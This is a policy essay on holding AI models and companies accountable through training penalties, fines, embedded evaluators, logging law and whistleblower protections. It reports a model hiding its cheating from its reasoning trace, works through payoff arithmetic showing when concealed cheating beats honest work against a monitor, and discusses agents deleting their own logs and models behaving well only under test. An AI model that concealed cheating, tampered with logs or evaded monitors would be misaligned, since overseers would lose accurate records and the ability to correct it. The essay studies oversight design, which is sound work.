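### Penalizing a model through training

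In reinforcement learning, a company can deduct points whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. This penalty changes the system that misbehaved and every copy made from it, and it doesn't require a court. But training responds to what the monitor catches, which may differ from what the model did. In the standard example, an OpenAI model learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning trace.

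Arithmetic shows when a training penalty backfires. In a hypothetical example, a model earns 1 point for passing a programming test and loses P points if the monitor flags its work. Honest work passes the test half the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of it. Cheating always passes the test. The monitor flags 95% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating.

| Behaviour | Average score | With P = 1 | With P = 4 |
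|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 − 0.05P | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Open cheating | 1 − 0.95P | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − 0.2P | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 1, concealed cheating scores best, so training pushes the model towards it. Honest work scores best only if the penalty is above about 3.3. If a better monitor flags 60% of concealed cheating, a penalty of just over 0.9 is enough. But if the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, cheating scores half a point more whatever the penalty.

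Real training may depart from this result, since a model may never try the concealed version or may not settle on the highest-scoring behaviour. Still, the result matches the theory of fines for people and firms, in which harsher penalties encourage concealment unless concealed violations also become more likely to be detected.

A training penalty also differs from a fine in how it changes behavior. A truck driver who hears that a colleague was fined may start keeping honest logs even if he was never caught himself. Training changes a model through the episodes that the company scores, and a deployed copy that deletes a log may have finished its task and shut down before anyone notices. Training is therefore closer to repairing a faulty part than to deterring an offender. Companies will want to correct a model that tampers with logs, but someone has to give them a reason to look for the tampering.

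### Penalizing the company

A company has money to lose and can redesign its systems. A fine for a missing log also doesn't depend on an agent's intent, because the company owes it whether the agent deleted the log or an engineer entered a wrong setting.

Firms have a mixed record of complying under threat of penalties. Plants in the Surat pollution market held enough permits in 99% of cases, under a rule that took fines from a deposit they had already paid. Volkswagen cheated for years despite the risk of enormous losses, and Carnival broke the terms of its sentence while under court supervision. These cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that penalties that follow almost automatically work better than penalties that are merely large.

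More than one company may be involved when an agent's records are incomplete. Suppose a bank rents an agent from an AI developer and gives it permission to delete files, and the agent deletes its own log. The bank could have prevented this by withholding the permission. If the model had instead learned in training to leave certain actions out of its reports, only the developer could have corrected it. Holding the company that keeps the log responsible for its gaps is a workable starting point, because that company can use its contracts to recover the cost from a supplier at fault.

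Fines can also discourage companies from looking for their own failures. Anthropic published most of what outsiders know about the gaps in its monitoring. If every gap it disclosed had brought the same fine as a gap that an inspector found, the company would have had less reason to search. For a company that has already found a gap, disclosure is the cheaper choice if

D < qF

Here D is the fine for a disclosed gap, F is the fine for a concealed gap and q is the chance that an outsider discovers a concealed gap. If q is 10% and F is 20 million, D has to be below 2 million. A fine that low may not be enough to make the company prevent gaps. Raising q to 50% would allow a fine of up to 10 million for disclosed gaps, but that requires outsiders who can see inside the company.

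### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees are cited as a precedent in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which quotes the proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month.

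Anthropic announced in October that it had brought in six METR employees. According to EconoTimes, they work on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides whether a given passage falls into one.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

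Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire studies the calculations inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

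The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

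### How the arrangements compare with what worked for auditors

Gujarat's trial made auditors more honest by changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. China's experience with monitoring contractors suggests that side business is also a risk.

| | Human monitors | Anthropic's evaluators | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | Random assignment in Gujarat | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
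| Who pays? | A central fund in Gujarat | Donors pay METR; Anthropic pays Accenture | Donors pay METR; Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Who re-checks? | Colleges repeated 20% of Gujarat's readings | Outsiders cannot see most of METR's key evidence | A board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
| Other business? | Reported pollution fell after Chinese cities hired their assigned firms | Accenture is a major customer | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

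The largest departure from the Gujarat design is that both companies chose their own evaluators, which is the first weakness the trial removed. A company deserves credit for voluntarily choosing a strict evaluator, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Transluce, for example, intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details are not final, so OpenAI controls something Transluce wants while Transluce is writing its first report.

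Payment looks better, at least for METR. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need a company's money to survive. The companies do give it a significant amount of free computing as tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. For its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR took only tokens and used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce has similar terms at OpenAI, which covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks.

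Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much closer to Gujarat's old system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government funding. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

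In China, the problem was that cities could give their monitoring firms other contracts, whereas Accenture already had a large commercial relationship with Anthropic when it became an evaluator. Accenture depends on Claude working well, which could make it a demanding evaluator or make it reluctant to criticize. A Gujarat-style remedy would pay Accenture from a central fund and assign it to a company whose products it does not rely on.

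Goodfire's position is also awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Such work may help OpenAI's researchers, but it is less useful to outsiders who want an independent opinion.

### Favours other than money

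An evaluator can be financially secure and still depend on the company, because nobody else can provide access to its models. After its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, and these accommodations are small, but they resemble the non-cash favours in Tirole's account of supervisors and workers.

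Gyges goes further, arguing that METR cannot be a meaningful check. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

The hardest objection to answer is that the companies can revoke METR's access. The charge that METR is too close to them is less convincing as a prediction of what it will publish, because METR staff have tested the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI and reported new vulnerabilities in each. An effort the size of METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic would be a thin basis for supervising a whole company. That assessment was a serious study of one question, with about fifteen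 interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

### Re-checking an evaluator's work

In Gujarat, engineers could repeat an auditor's reading within weeks, but an AI evaluation is harder to repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has noted that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights.

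METR's autumn assessment shows why a re-check would be worthwhile. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An evaluator who wanted to please or embarrass the company could therefore change the result considerably by choosing a different method, without falsifying any data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR published this range, which limits the problem. A second team with the same data could check whether the range is complete. The company would have little reason to object on grounds of secrecy if that team were already working in its offices under the same rules.

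Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then compare the public report with the full one, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed and will not repeat the tests.

### Gaps that readers can see

The new arrangements make it easier to see what evaluators could not do. In METR's early pilot, a company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so readers would not have known that a fifth company had taken part and left. Apollo and Transluce have announced their projects in advance, so people will notice if one of Apollo's two promised reports never appears.

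Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Nobody could get a similar list of the exemptions that Indian health officials granted to nurses. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets OpenAI, the party being monitored, block employees' claims that Apollo can't verify independently. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

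A more serious restriction is that Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The public report will cover released models. The internal ones may be more capable and have fewer outside users to notice their faults, but for those the public has to rely on the board committee.

### Legal duties on logs and incidents

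All these arrangements are voluntary, and the law so far requires much less access. But some laws require records and incident reports, and a few penalize a bad record even if no harm results.

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring, apply from December 2027. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Failing to do so is an offence in itself, with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request has a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1%.

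This difference could create a bad incentive. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has lost its logs and an authority asks for them. If the company admits the loss, it faces a fine of up to €300 million. If it invents a log and the authority finds out, it faces up to €400 million in total for both breaches. At the maximum fines, inventing the log carries a lower expected fine if the chance of discovery is below 75%. In practice, authorities take intent into account and could fine an honest company far less than the maximum, which would remove much of the incentive, but the limits on fines do not by themselves guarantee this.

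The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models avoid this problem, because fines for breaches of duty and for misleading answers have the same ceiling of €15 million or 3%. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a monitor that was off for eleven months without causing known harm would probably not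 count.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to treating tampering as an incident. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also requires companies to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they publish, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

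The maximum penalty under the California law is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation over five years. The law also has no general requirement to log what agents do. A company that records little will discover few incidents to report. Similarly, the railway that told its investigators not to document evidence had less to hand over in court. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

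Federal policy on evaluators relies largely on promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Under an older, general federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, whether or not investigators prove the conduct they were looking into. But this offence requires a person with intent, so there may be nobody to charge if an agent deletes a log and no employee meant it to. That is a good reason for a separate civil fine on the company for the missing log.

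### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning some of the voluntary measures into law. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

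A law of this kind would address Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access whenever it likes. It would also let evaluators challenge redactions without worrying that they won't be invited back. How much it helped would depend on details such as who assigns the evaluators and who rules on disputed redactions. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

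Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The concern is reasonable here because a company that can plan to spend $1 billion on evaluation can meet a requirement to host evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a leading developer has influence over rules it helps draft.

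However, the charge does not show that the measures would fail. Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, which could lose months to a waiting period or have its training blocked. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large firms by applying the rules only above a certain size or level of capability and by paying evaluators from a levy that rises with revenue. They can also take the design of the monitoring away from the companies. The Gujarat reform suggests checking whether the monitored company keeps any control over choosing, paying or retaining its evaluator. A law that left companies such control would deserve more of Sacks's criticism.

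### Approval before use and self-certification

The EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists. AI in products such as medical devices more often needs an outside body's approval. Self-certification is cheap and quick, but American regulators have revoked dozens of truck logging devices that their makers had certified.

Approving an agent before use is difficult because the approved system may soon change. Engineers separately update the model, the software around it (the harness) and the agent's permissions. Solaiman has pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, and that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An approval from March may therefore be little evidence of how the agent behaves in June, even if the model is the same. A model that recognises tests may also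 show the approved behaviour only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did.

Approving an agent's logging system may be more practical than approving the agent itself, because the logging system has a narrower function and need not change every time the model does. An examiner can deliberately delete or alter entries to see whether the system reveals the tampering, then repeat the test without notice after the system is in use. This would give investigators a record they could rely on if the agent turned out to be unsafe, though it would not show that the agent is safe.

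### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a gap before any evaluator does. EU law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law offers a reward. The American law on ships' oil records does, and the engineer who exposed the Caribbean Princess received $1 million under it.

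Under current penalties, at least, a share of the fine would be worth less at an AI company. Half of California's maximum fine would be $500,000 per violation. An employee with several million dollars of company shares could lose more than that from the resulting scandal, in addition to the damage to their career in a small industry. To be large enough, awards would have to come from larger fines or a separate fund. They would also have to cover reports of missing or altered records, because otherwise an employee who noticed that logs had vanished would earn nothing until somebody was hurt.

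As shipowners have argued, awards could encourage employees to save up complaints they might otherwise have raised internally. One answer is to pay the full award to someone who reported the problem inside the company first and got no adequate response within a fixed time.

Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to report problems, since they work in the same building and understand the work. OpenAI's rules make this harder for Apollo, because an unapproved employee who approaches the team cannot have a substantive conversation without OpenAI's involvement. This protects confidential information but removes the privacy an employee would need to make a complaint. An exception for reports of missing, altered or disabled monitoring would expose very little that OpenAI has reason to keep secret.
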